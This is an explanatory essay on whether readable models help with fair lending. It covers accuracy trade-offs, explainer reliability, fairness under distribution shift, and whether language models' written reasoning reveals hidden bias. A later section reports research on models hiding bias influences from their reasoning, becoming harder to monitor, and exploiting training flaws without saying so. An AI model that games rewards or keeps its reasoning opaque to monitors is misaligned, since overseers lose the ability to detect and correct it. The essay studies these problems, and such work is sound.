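The gap also depends on the lender's data. With 750 past loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673, so a small lender would gain almost nothing by switching from logistic regression to CatBoost. When the researchers removed defaults until they made up only one loan in 400, logistic regression did slightly better than CatBoost (0.689 against 0.683), though TabPFN-3 was still ahead at 0.718.

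AUC also doesn't measure whether a model predicts the right number of defaults, which lenders care about. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 sets of records, by 1.4 percentage points on average. The average error for logistic regression was less than a tenth of a point. Lenders can correct this kind of error afterwards, but only if they know about it.

Earlier studies also disagree about how much less accurate readable models are. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque models were only modestly more accurate, and a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off. The policy study also did not find readable models easier to explain, which should worry their advocates more than a small loss of accuracy.

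A lender that decides on a readable model still has to choose which kind. Lending decisions sort cases into two categories. On the 79 datasets with this kind of task, Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking among the readable methods. They also could not reliably predict which method would perform best from features of the dataset, such as its size and how evenly the outcomes were split. The lender will probably have to try several designs and keep the best, and it can't assume that the design that worked for another lender will work for it.

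### How readable are the accurate ones?

The comparisons also make readable models look slightly better than they are, because the most accurate ones can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that explainable boosting machines often learn such irregular shapes that people can't interpret them or check them against what they know. The problem is worst for terms that combine two inputs, which appear as contour plots. If a plot of age against income has a small dip for 43-year-olds earning £31,000, a loan officer can see the dip but can't tell whether it reflects something about borrowers or an accident of the data.

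Koike's alternative limits the joint effect of each pair of inputs to one simple shape, a smooth hill that can be steeper on one side than the other. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as versions that don't restrict the shape of these effects. Adding more hills made it more accurate but gave people more to inspect. If these results hold for loan data, a lender could have an additive model that is both accurate and easy to check, but six datasets is a small sample.

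Models built from very wide tables are harder to explain. One of the loan datasets had 2,986 columns. For any table with more than 99 usable columns, Baesens and colleagues first combined the columns into at most 99 new ones, each a weighted mixture of the originals. Logistic regression on these mixtures is still a simple formula, but nobody could explain to an applicant what her value for "component 17" means. Merry and colleagues suggest that people might still understand a model with thousands of inputs if the inputs fall into meaningful groups, such as income, debts and payment history. They accept that this may be impossible when a computer has generated the inputs.

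### Images, text and language models

The reply fails more clearly for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself, so a rule about one pixel explains nothing useful. Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks work on images with little or no loss of accuracy, but people can follow only the last part of their calculations. This matters to any lender that wants to use applicants' letters or photographs of a house as well as tabular data.

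Some researchers have tried to extend readable designs to language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) made a language model pass its calculations through a layer of named concepts. Their models classified texts about as accurately as ordinary ones, and sometimes more accurately. They also built a version that writes text and used its concepts to detect harmful output and steer the model away from it.

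Another approach is to remove most of the connections inside the network. Merry and colleagues argue that this should help because a unit with few connections marks out a part that people can study separately. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of a model's weights to be zero, then isolated the parts that performed simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code. These parts were often small enough for people to understand.

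Making the weights sparser made the models less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The language models people use every day have billions. The tasks also had nothing to do with fairness. A lender who knows how a model closes a quotation mark still can't tell whether it would treat two applicants with different surnames equally.

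Researchers have made some progress with foundation models for tables too. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports interpretable structure in the internal values of TabPFN models, the family that did best on the loan data. But it calls these models opaque and says that most work on explaining models for tables only ranks the inputs by importance after training. For now, a lender that chooses TabPFN-3 for its accuracy cannot read its model.

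### Comparing two lenders

If one lender publishes a list of four rules and another publishes an additive model with ten curves, a regulator has no common unit for comparing how easy the two models are to understand. Counting the parts doesn't help, because four rules are not obviously simpler than four curves. Billa and colleagues faced this problem when they compared 16 methods. They concluded that interpretability "is not directly comparable across heterogeneous model classes", and compared the methods mainly by accuracy instead.

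The test that Merry and colleagues propose applies to every kind of model, since anyone can draw a rule list, a regression or a neural network as a graph. But a model either passes or fails, so the test would not rank two lenders whose models both pass. Merry and colleagues consider measuring how much of a model an explanation covers, but warn against relying on that measure. An explanation could cover 90% of a model and leave out the part that uses postcodes as a proxy for race.

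The lack of a common scale matters less if the regulator wants to compare how fair the lenders are, because even a perfect explanation wouldn't include the approval rates. The regulator could measure those by running both models on the same 1,000 test applicants. If the first lender's model approves 52% of one group and 48% of the other, and the second's approves 55% and 40%, the demographic parity gaps are 4 and 15 percentage points. The regulator can rank the models on this measure without reading either one.

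The comparison should use the same applicants for both lenders. If each lender reported figures for its own applicants, the second might have a larger gap only because the groups that apply to it differ more in income. The lenders would also need to use the same definitions, for example of what counts as a default. Similarly, Baesens and colleagues argue that even if every bank used the same foundation model, their risk estimates would not be comparable if their data and definitions differed.

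Explanations are useful again when the regulator wants to know why two models disagree. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit records in which the scores from three American credit bureaus differed by at least 50 points for 29% of people. They suggest that the bureaus' systems either have different hidden biases or are highly arbitrary. Comparing the scores can reveal the disagreement, but explaining it would require looking at the formulas.

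### When the lender replaces the model

Toreini and colleagues present it as an advantage of their protocol that it keeps working when the owner replaces the model. The procedure can be reused, but any assurance about a particular model, including the protocol's result, applies only to that model. If the lender measured a gap of two points last year and has since installed a new model, it has to run the protocol again to measure the new model's gap.

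When a lender replaces its model, a computer can repeat a fairness measurement as soon as the new model has made its predictions, but a new explanation needs people to write it and other people to read it. Merry and colleagues call a model *explainable* if a full explanation of it is possible, and *explained* if somebody has written that explanation and checked it. A lender that swaps one explainable model for another therefore has an unexplained model until someone does this work again. Merry and colleagues admit that the work takes a lot of time and that there are no tools to help with it.

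How much of the explanation has to be redone depends on the replacement model. If the lender keeps the same design and refits it to a new year of data, much of the old explanation may still apply. Bin Tareaf and colleagues fitted their additive model separately to the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the 2023 curves stayed within the margins of uncertainty of the 2022 curves. A doctor who had learned to read the first model could have read the second almost immediately. Someone would still need to check the new curves for changes, but that is easier than starting from scratch. If the lender moves from a rule list to an additive model, probably none of the old explanation will be usable.

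Opaque models from outside suppliers may change more often than the lender would like. Baesens and colleagues point out that the supplier of a foundation model can alter its predictions through new weights or a software update, even if the lender changes nothing. The lender needs a way to notice such changes and decide when to test the model again. A lender that wrote its own list of four rules doesn't have this problem.

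### What the model-agnostic methods leave out

A lender that wants to avoid all these restrictions can use methods that work on any model. It can measure outcomes or apply a post-hoc explainer such as LIME or SHAP. The heart attack study is a good test of both methods, because the researchers used them on a readable model and could see what the methods missed.

Measuring outcomes revealed a serious problem without any need to read the model. At the threshold the researchers had chosen, the explainable boosting machine detected 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women. Using a readable model did not prevent this gap, which averaged 12.8 points over five repetitions with different random splits of the data, compared with 12.7 points for XGBoost, an opaque model similar to CatBoost.

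The additive model let the researchers trace where the gap came from, which they could not have done from the detection rates alone. The model used sex both on its own and in combination with age, general health and smoking. When the researchers deleted every term that involved sex, the gap fell by about two thirds, to 4.3 points. This suggests that the sex terms accounted for most of the disparity, although the researchers attribute most of it to proxies. The remaining third presumably came from other inputs that differ between men and women.

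The researchers then repaired the model by editing the sex terms and adjusting the starting value for each sex, which reduced the gap to 1.0 points. They call this an auditable repair because anyone can see in the model what they changed. However, using different thresholds for men and women reduced the gap to 1.3 points, and to 1.1 points for XGBoost, so the opaque model was just as easy to repair. As expected from Chouldechova's formula, both repairs also widened the difference between men and women in the share of flagged people who had actually had a heart attack, from 3.8 to 7.0 points.

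Post-hoc explainers are meant to supply the missing reasons for any model, but those reasons can be wrong. The researchers knew exactly how important each input was to the additive model, so they could check whether LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the inputs correctly. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It put about 86% of pairs of inputs in the right order with 25 samples, and about 94% with 500. LIME ordered about 81% correctly, and more samples did not help.

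LIME also did poorly at naming the ten most important inputs, getting about four of them wrong. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say that it misidentified roughly half, which slightly overstates the error. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one, and got 0.45. If two lists of ten share *k* inputs, this figure is *k* / (20 − *k*), so *k* is about 6. Some of the mismatch may be because LIME measures how a prediction responds to changes around one person, which isn't quite the same as an input's average importance across everybody.

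The test covered only these average rankings, not the explanations given to individuals. But it was easy in one respect, because an additive model is much simpler than the black boxes that people usually need LIME to explain. If a lender used LIME on its own opaque model and sex came eleventh, a regulator would have no exact ranking to compare that result with.

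## Does a language model's account of its own decision reveal bias?

A language model that is asked to give reasons with its decision is a self-explaining model. Such models seem to avoid the problem that every explainable design is tied to one kind of model. A lender can give almost any language model an application, ask for a decision with reasons, and get a fluent paragraph about income and debts. The same request works for job applications or medical notes, and it still works if the lender switches to another company's model.

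Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chain-of-thought reasoning, 244 also presented it as a way to make the model interpretable. The share was 38% (16 of 42) for papers on medical AI and 63% (17 of 27) for papers on autonomous systems.

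### Reasons are further output

In a rule list, the rules that explain a decision are the same rules that produced it. If no rule mentions sex, two applicants who differ only in sex must get the same result. A language model computes each word from billions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, and it generates its stated reasons the same way. Those reasons may describe what produced the decision, but nothing in how an ordinary language model is built guarantees that they do.

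A language model's stated reasons can influence its decision only if the model writes them first, because they then become part of the input for the decision. Even then, the application is also part of the input, so the applicant's name could influence the decision directly, or influence which arguments the model writes down, without appearing in any of them.

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that these explanations come from genuine introspection. It points out that a model may give a coherent but misleading rationale, for example because models tend to tell users what they want to hear. The same question can produce different decisions and reasons on different runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Asking for reasons can also change how well the model performs, so a lender that asks for them only during an audit may be auditing a system that behaves differently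 from the one it uses to assess applicants.

An earlier test, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. A lender therefore can't assume that the reasons models give are equally reliable across models or tasks.

### Changing one attribute

Researchers need a way to detect bias that doesn't depend on the model's stated reasons if they want to check whether those reasons leave something out. They usually change one attribute of a case, keep everything else the same, and compare the two decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) traces this method to audit studies of human employers. In a well-known 2003 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared how employers responded to names such as Emily and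 Greg and names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

Suppose a lender gives a language model 1,000 applications twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The model approves 500 applicants under both names and rejects 440 under both. It approves 40 only as women and 20 only as men. The approval rates are 54% and 52%, and the gap comes entirely from the 60 applications whose result changed:

gap = (40 − 20) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points

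Some of the 60 changes may be random, since the model might have changed its answer even with the same name. But random changes should favour each sex about equally often. If all 60 were random, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen only about 1.4% of the time.

This method detects the direct use of an attribute, or of a proxy that the researcher thinks to change, but not the combined effect of everything else that differs between groups. It therefore measures something different from demographic parity or equal opportunity. The invented lender's rule about income and recent defaults would pass, because changing an applicant's group would not change any decision, yet the rule approved one group twice as often as the other.

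Turpin, Michael and colleagues applied the method to written reasoning in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, which affected the answers but did not appear in the written reasoning. This ruled out the simplest explanation, that the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer.

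### Race and sex in hiring

Karvonen and Marks applied the method to job applications. They gave language models 111 real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns to suggest race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. They always told the models not to discriminate, using four different instructions, and averaged the results.

With short, simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. Adding realistic details, such as the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, raised Mistral Small's gap in favour of black candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10%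 of candidates.

Whenever the details produced a gap, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in the company's description were responsible, but removing them made little difference.

They then searched the written reasoning for signs of this, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or sex. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose black candidates and women 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's race or sex had changed the decision, but the reasoning did not acknowledge either in any of these cases.

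Finding no disclosures in 63 cases doesn't rule out a low disclosure rate. If the model disclosed the influence in one case in 20, a sample of this size would still contain no disclosures about 4% of the time. Some decisions may also have changed by chance, leaving no influence to disclose, though chance can't easily explain a 10-point gap in one direction.

Removing names did not solve the problem, because the models also picked up on proxies for race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically black universities. A university can also signal prestige, but suppressing the models' internal representation of race reduced the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

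The prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers would normally include, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to actual hiring. The absence of any mention of bias in the models' reasoning is harder to dismiss, since the models were explaining the same decisions that had changed.

### Loans and attributes nobody thought to test

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to examine race and sex. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of attributes and tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans. For loans, their method works as follows:

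1. A language model reads 30 of the 2,500 invented applications and suggests attributes that might matter. It does not see any decisions.
2. It writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute. A further check discards attributes whose versions also differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. Where the two decisions differ, another language model judges whether the reasoning cites the attribute. If more than 30% of these responses do, the researchers drop the attribute, because the model is fairly open about it.
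5. They test whether the remaining changes lean in one direction more than chance would explain. The more attributes they try, the stronger the evidence they require for each.

These are the attributes that affected loan decisions and that the reasoning mostly left out:

| Attribute that raised the approval rate | Models affected, out of 7 | Size of the effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
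| Better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| A more formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Belonging to a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

A lender that tested only for race and sex would have missed the effects of English and tone. Both could be proxies for national origin or education, although Arcuschin and colleagues leave users to decide which effects are unfair.

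The effect of religion appeared in Claude Sonnet 4. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one version on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Someone who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

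Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds much more often. Its reasoning on unaltered applications mentioned one attribute related to race 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions it sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour because it "adds diversity value", but in loans it tended to call such facts "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting".

Arcuschin and colleagues count an attribute as mentioned even when the model calls it irrelevant, so their method can drop an attribute that still affects the decision. Whether a model mentions an attribute therefore doesn't show whether the attribute mattered.

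The method was tested on a model instructed to favour or disfavour certain attributes, either openly or in secret. It caught 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. It can still miss biases that the first language model doesn't suggest. It can also mistake a side effect of the rewriting for a bias, though similar results across thousands of applications and several companies' models make this less likely as a general explanation.

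Training a model to reason at length did not seem to make it more open about its biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a related model that lacked this training. On loan decisions, both had the same number of unmentioned biases, although the biases differed.

### Is written reasoning becoming more informative?

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may disclose even less. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, measured models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and to control what their written reasoning contains. Both abilities make the reasoning less useful to someone monitoring the model.

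Models improved at the first ability when their underlying training made them better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture. Training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could improve the second. Pachocki and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect indicators, but expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which already reports a decline compared with earlier models.

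The UK AI Security Institute likewise reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the hardest problems they solve this way take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from 6.

This trend probably changes less for a lender than for someone monitoring a model that writes complicated software. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. Résumé screening is easy enough that a model can decide without written reasoning and still write a plausible justification, and the same is probably true of simple loan applications. As models improve, they will be able to do more tasks without written reasoning.

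Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. The method improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful. But such a reward might not reveal bias, because "The debts are too high, so I reject the application" is highly informative about the decision even if the model would have accepted the same debts from another applicant.

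### The case for reading the reasons

A model's written reasons can still contain information about how it behaves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by having some models predict the behaviour of others, with and without those models' explanations. The explanations raised the share of correct predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

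This is compatible with the evidence on hidden bias, because a model's reasons can help people predict most of its decisions without revealing its bias. Suppose a model decides loans by income and debts, but the applicant's sex changes 3 decisions in 100. Someone who learned from the reasons exactly how the model uses income and debts, but nothing about sex, could still predict about 97 decisions in 100.

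*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against calling such omissions unfaithful, because reasoning that leaves out a factor may be incomplete rather than false. That is fair when the stated reasons contributed to the decision. It is less convincing in the religion example, where the same debts appeared in the explanations for opposite decisions and so can't account for the difference. Even if the explanation is only incomplete, it leaves out what an applicant worried about discrimination needs to know.

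Others reply that reasoning can be useful without being complete. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports experiments which suggest that written reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR, which evaluates AI models, recommends treating the reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model with difficult tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and outputs.

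A related OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, measures this by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that searched for mentions of race or sex in Karvonen and Marks's 63 cases would score zero, because it would catch none of them. OpenAI's result is about misbehaviour that often requires planning, and planning leaves more traces in the reasoning than a slight preference between two similar applicants does.

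A model's written reasoning can omit even deliberate misbehaviour. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* describes research at Anthropic in which models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks almost never mentioned doing so in most of the tests. One response was that the exploits needed little reasoning, so the models had no need to write about them. If that is right, a lender still has little reason for comfort, because favouring one group needs hardly any reasoning either.

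### What a lender can conclude

A model's written explanations are most useful to a lender as leads. If some of them mention religion, the lender has a good reason to change the religion in the applications and compare the decisions. The lender still has to run this comparison even if none of them mention it. In the Claude Sonnet 4 results, about one in eight of the affected responses cited religion, so an auditor who read several hundred would probably notice, but an applicant who read only her own probably would not.

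If the lender changes the applicant's sex in 1,000 typical applications and no decision changes, it can be about 95% confident that sex changes fewer than 3 decisions in 1,000. This would justify trust in that one property of the model, but not in equal approval rates or equal opportunity. The result would also hold only for the prompt the lender tested. The models Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair until the prompt described the employer, so the lender needs to test the exact instructions it uses and repeat the test when they change.

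## Does a fair, readable model stay fair in a new setting?

A readable model can become more or less fair when a lender takes it to a new town, even if nobody changes a single rule. This is probably what Toreini and colleagues mean when they call transparent designs scenario-specific, but the phrase could refer to four different changes:

- The population changes. Applicants in the new town have other incomes, debts and credit histories.
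- The recorded outcome changes its meaning. Two sets of records may use a word such as "default" for different things.
- The fairness measure that matters changes. People may care most about approval rates in one place and about mistaken rejections in another.
- The audience changes. An explanation that suits loan officers may mean little to applicants.

### A second town

Suppose the lender uses its rule about income and recent defaults in a second town, where 100 people from each group apply. The rule passes 50 people in group 0 and 48 in group 1. In the first town it passed 60 and 30, so the demographic parity gap has fallen from 30 points to 2. The model is the same, and the lender's explanations describe it as accurately as before.

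Chance could explain part of the fall, but it would rarely produce a fall of 28 points on its own. If these applicants are a random sample of the people who will apply, the true gap in the second town could plausibly be anything from 16 points in favour of group 0 to 12 points in favour of group 1.

Other measures don't necessarily improve when demographic parity does. Suppose the rule still approves 90% of the people in group 0 who would repay and 30% of those who would not, and still approves 80% and about 9% in group 1. Only the number of people who would repay differs from the first town, with about 33 instead of 50 in group 0 and about 55 instead of 30 in group 1. The rule then approves about 30 + 20 = 50 people in group 0 and 44 + 4 = 48 in group 1. The approval rates are almost equal, but the equal opportunity gap is still 10 points.

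*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that if only the share of qualified people changes within each group, a model's equalised odds stay exactly the same, but its demographic parity can change.

A move can change more than that share. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out conditions under which each gap is certain to stay the same. For the lender, they amount to this:

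- The demographic parity gap stays the same if each group has the same mix of incomes and credit histories in both towns.
- The equalised odds gap stays the same if, within each group, the people who would repay have the same mix in both towns, and so do the people who would not.

The second condition would fail if a factory in the second town had closed and many reliable borrowers had missed payments that year. The rule would reject more people who would repay, and if the factory had mostly employed one group, the equal opportunity gap would change too. The lender can't check either condition without data from the second town.

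### Moving models between states and hospitals

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models on US census data from individual states to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested each model in the other states. The demographic parity gap between racial groups changed unpredictably and sometimes shrank. Even a model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in its home state could violate it in another.

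The gaps were much steadier over time. A model trained on national data from 2014 had almost the same gap in every year up to 2018, although it became slightly less accurate. This is encouraging for a lender that stays in one place. But the American economy was fairly calm in those years, and a recession might have a larger effect.

A lender with many branches also has to decide whether to apply a fairness correction nationally or state by state. Ding and colleagues corrected one national model and reduced its gap between white and black people from 17.7 points to 0.3. Large gaps in opposite directions in different states could still cancel out to give a national gap near zero. Training and correcting a separate model for each state also brought the overall gap close to zero and raised accuracy from 79.2% to 80.2%.

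*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) found a more regular pattern in census data. Two standard methods kept models within a tight fairness limit, but the models' overall rate of positive predictions fell below target in states where one group made up a larger share of the population.

Schrouff and colleagues studied two medical models. The first, trained on 12,024 cases from two US states, identified skin conditions from photographs. On other US cases, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were older and had a different mix of skin conditions, and the photographs differed too, so neither of the requirements for a stable gap held.

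The second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. The researchers trained it on patients in a hospital's general units and tested it in the same hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7. The gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 got less accurate predictions than others in the general units and more accurate ones in the cardiac units.

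Schrouff and colleagues then corrected the second model to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, however, the gap rose to 11.4 points and the violation of equalised odds rose from 0.05 to 0.16. A lender that used FairCORELS to find a fair rule list for the first town would run a similar risk in the second.

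### The same word for different outcomes

Two sets of records can use the same name for different outcomes. If a loan counts as in default at 30 days overdue in the first town's records and at 90 in the second's, some people who count as defaulters in the first town would count as good borrowers in the second. The equal opportunity gap could therefore change even if the applicants were identical, but the demographic parity gap would not, because it doesn't use the outcome.

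The choice of income threshold in the census task can strongly affect measured fairness. In 1994, an income above $50,000 put someone in the top 24% of earners overall, but in the top 12% of black earners and the top 11% of women. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, the fairness gaps changed substantially, and removing them reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The FairCORELS lists for census data used the $50,000 threshold, and their gaps might be quite different with another one. The share of people above a fixed threshold also changes over time. In the 2018 data, about 37% earned more than $50,000.

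Criminal records raise the same problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, compared defendants in Kentucky and Broward County. Their Kentucky data includes only prior arrests that led to convictions, while their Broward data includes all prior arrests. They define reoffending as a new charge that leads to a conviction, but their description of the Broward outcomes mentions only charges and arrests. Reoffending rates for some ages exceed 50% in Broward and stay below 40% in Kentucky, and part of that difference may come from what each dataset counts.

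### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues call the social side of this problem the portability trap in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). People fall into it when they reuse a technical solution without understanding that it may mislead or do harm in another social context. Selbst and colleagues think programmers are especially prone to this because they are trained to value code that works anywhere. The same software can predict loan defaults, reoffending or job performance, but what counts as a fair prediction differs between the three.

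Selbst and colleagues conclude that the social context has to determine the choice of fairness measure. For example, an employer that wrongly rejects a résumé ends the candidate's chances, while wrongly accepting one only leads to an extra interview. A court that wrongly labels a defendant dangerous may keep an innocent person in jail. In lending, *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes earlier research that favoured equalised odds because mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections have different costs. Since a model usually can't satisfy every measure, a lender that has to meet a different one in the second town may need a different model there.

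Selbst and colleagues add that fairness concerns can differ even between neighbouring courts, and that statistical methods for adapting a model to new data don't capture such differences. Kentucky is an example. Its judges receive the Public Safety Assessment, a published score that anyone can calculate by adding up points. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Megan Stevenson in which white defendants seemed to gain more from the score than black defendants statewide. Within each county, however, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. The statewide difference arose because judges in different counties used the score differently, which an auditor who examined only the formula and its predictions would have missed.

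The portability trap describes how moving a model to a new setting can do harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Two branches of one bank, with the same managers and under the same law, have far more in common than a bank and a criminal court.

### New readers

The fourth change affects the explanation more than the model. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a credit-scoring framework that tailors explanations to clients, loan officers and regulators, and to the stage of the loan. An applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision, while a regulator may want to know how the model treats applicants in general. The lender can provide both explanations without retraining the model.

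Two people can also understand an explanation equally well, but one may find it much more useful. Suppose the lender tells every rejected applicant that they would have been approved with a higher income. If rejected applicants in group 0 are typically £1,000 short of the threshold and those in group 1 are £6,000 short, the advice is much harder for group 1 to follow. As *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* points out, even when a model approves both groups at the same rate, one group may have to improve more to be approved.

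### Do opaque models travel better?

The objection would count against readable models in particular only if opaque models coped better with a move. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds in Kentucky and in Broward County, then tested each in both places. These are the AUCs for predicting any reoffending within two years:

| Model | Can people read it? | Tested in Broward, trained there | Tested in Broward, trained in Kentucky | Tested in Kentucky, trained there | Tested in Kentucky, trained in Broward |
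|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score table (RiskSLIM) | Yes | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.649 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes, with some effort | 0.663 | 0.612 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Random forest | No | 0.657 | 0.619 | 0.752 | 0.701 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.757 | 0.689 |

In every row, the model from elsewhere did worse than the local one, by roughly 0.04 to 0.07. The drop was slightly smaller for the opaque models in Broward, but smallest for the explainable boosting machine in Kentucky. The largest drop for this task, 0.120, was for a single decision tree moved from Broward to Kentucky, so some readable models do perform much worse in a new setting.

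Dataset size may explain some of the losses in Kentucky, because the Broward models learned from fewer than 2,000 records and the Kentucky models from about 200,000. But it can't explain the losses in Broward, where the Kentucky models did worse than the local ones despite training on far more data.

A lender that compared a model's results only with that model's past results could miss such a loss. The explainable boosting machine from Broward scored higher in Kentucky (0.704) than in Broward (0.663) because reoffending was easier to predict in Kentucky, but a local model would have scored 0.750 there.

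These results concern accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested fairness only in Kentucky, because the groups in Broward were too small, while Ding and Schrouff measured fairness after a move but used opaque models. None of the three studies measured a readable model's fairness gap after a move. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) has the same limitation. Its explainable model met the fairness thresholds for all 16 groups of patients at one Boston hospital, but the paper warns that the results may not apply to community and rural hospitals. Still, there is little reason to expect readability to keep a model fair in a new setting, since a fairness gap depends on the model's decisions and not on whether people can read it.

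*FairLens*, the preprint by Panigutti and colleagues that Toreini and colleagues cite for the objection, appears to offer another example of an opaque model that performs worse in a new setting. It compares the published performance of Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts diagnoses, with the model's performance on records from a Boston hospital. Recall at 10, the share of a patient's actual diagnoses that are among the model's top ten predictions, was 0.643 in the original publication and 0.481 in Boston.

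But the comparison is between two separately trained models. Panigutti and colleagues retrained Doctor AI on about 29,000 Boston patients, whereas its designers had used 260,000 patients from California. The comparison shows that a hospital shouldn't rely on a performance figure from elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a trained model got worse when it was moved. The journal version leaves out the original performance figure. The skin-condition model is much better evidence that opaque models can fail in a new place.

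Language models, which are also opaque, have a similar problem in lending. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested several on loan data from the United States, Germany and Ghana and found that the gaps between men and women depended on the model and the country.

A measured gap describes only the people in the data, so measuring outcomes doesn't avoid the problem either. The fairness protocol that Toreini and colleagues propose has this limit, as does any other audit. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records from a dataset on home-equity credit, trained a model on each and compared unfairness in the sample with unfairness in the full dataset. Fairness measures varied widely from sample to sample. The paper proposes reporting the worst gap across all populations that differ slightly from the sample. This worst-case gap was usually at least as large as the true gap, so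 it is a cautious estimate, but it covers only small differences between populations.

The *FairLens* audit shows how unstable such findings can be. In the preprint, the group with the least accurate predictions was 16 young black men on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. For the journal version, Panigutti and colleagues used the same hospital's records but divided them differently and revised the method. The worst result was then for 23 Asian women aged 25 to 45. They warn that extreme scores in small groups may be due to chance. Results for larger groups were more consistent, with the model often doing badly for patients over 65.

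In one respect, an explanation of a readable model depends less on the setting than an audit does. The lender's rule describes how the lender decides in both towns, but the 30-point gap is specific to the first.

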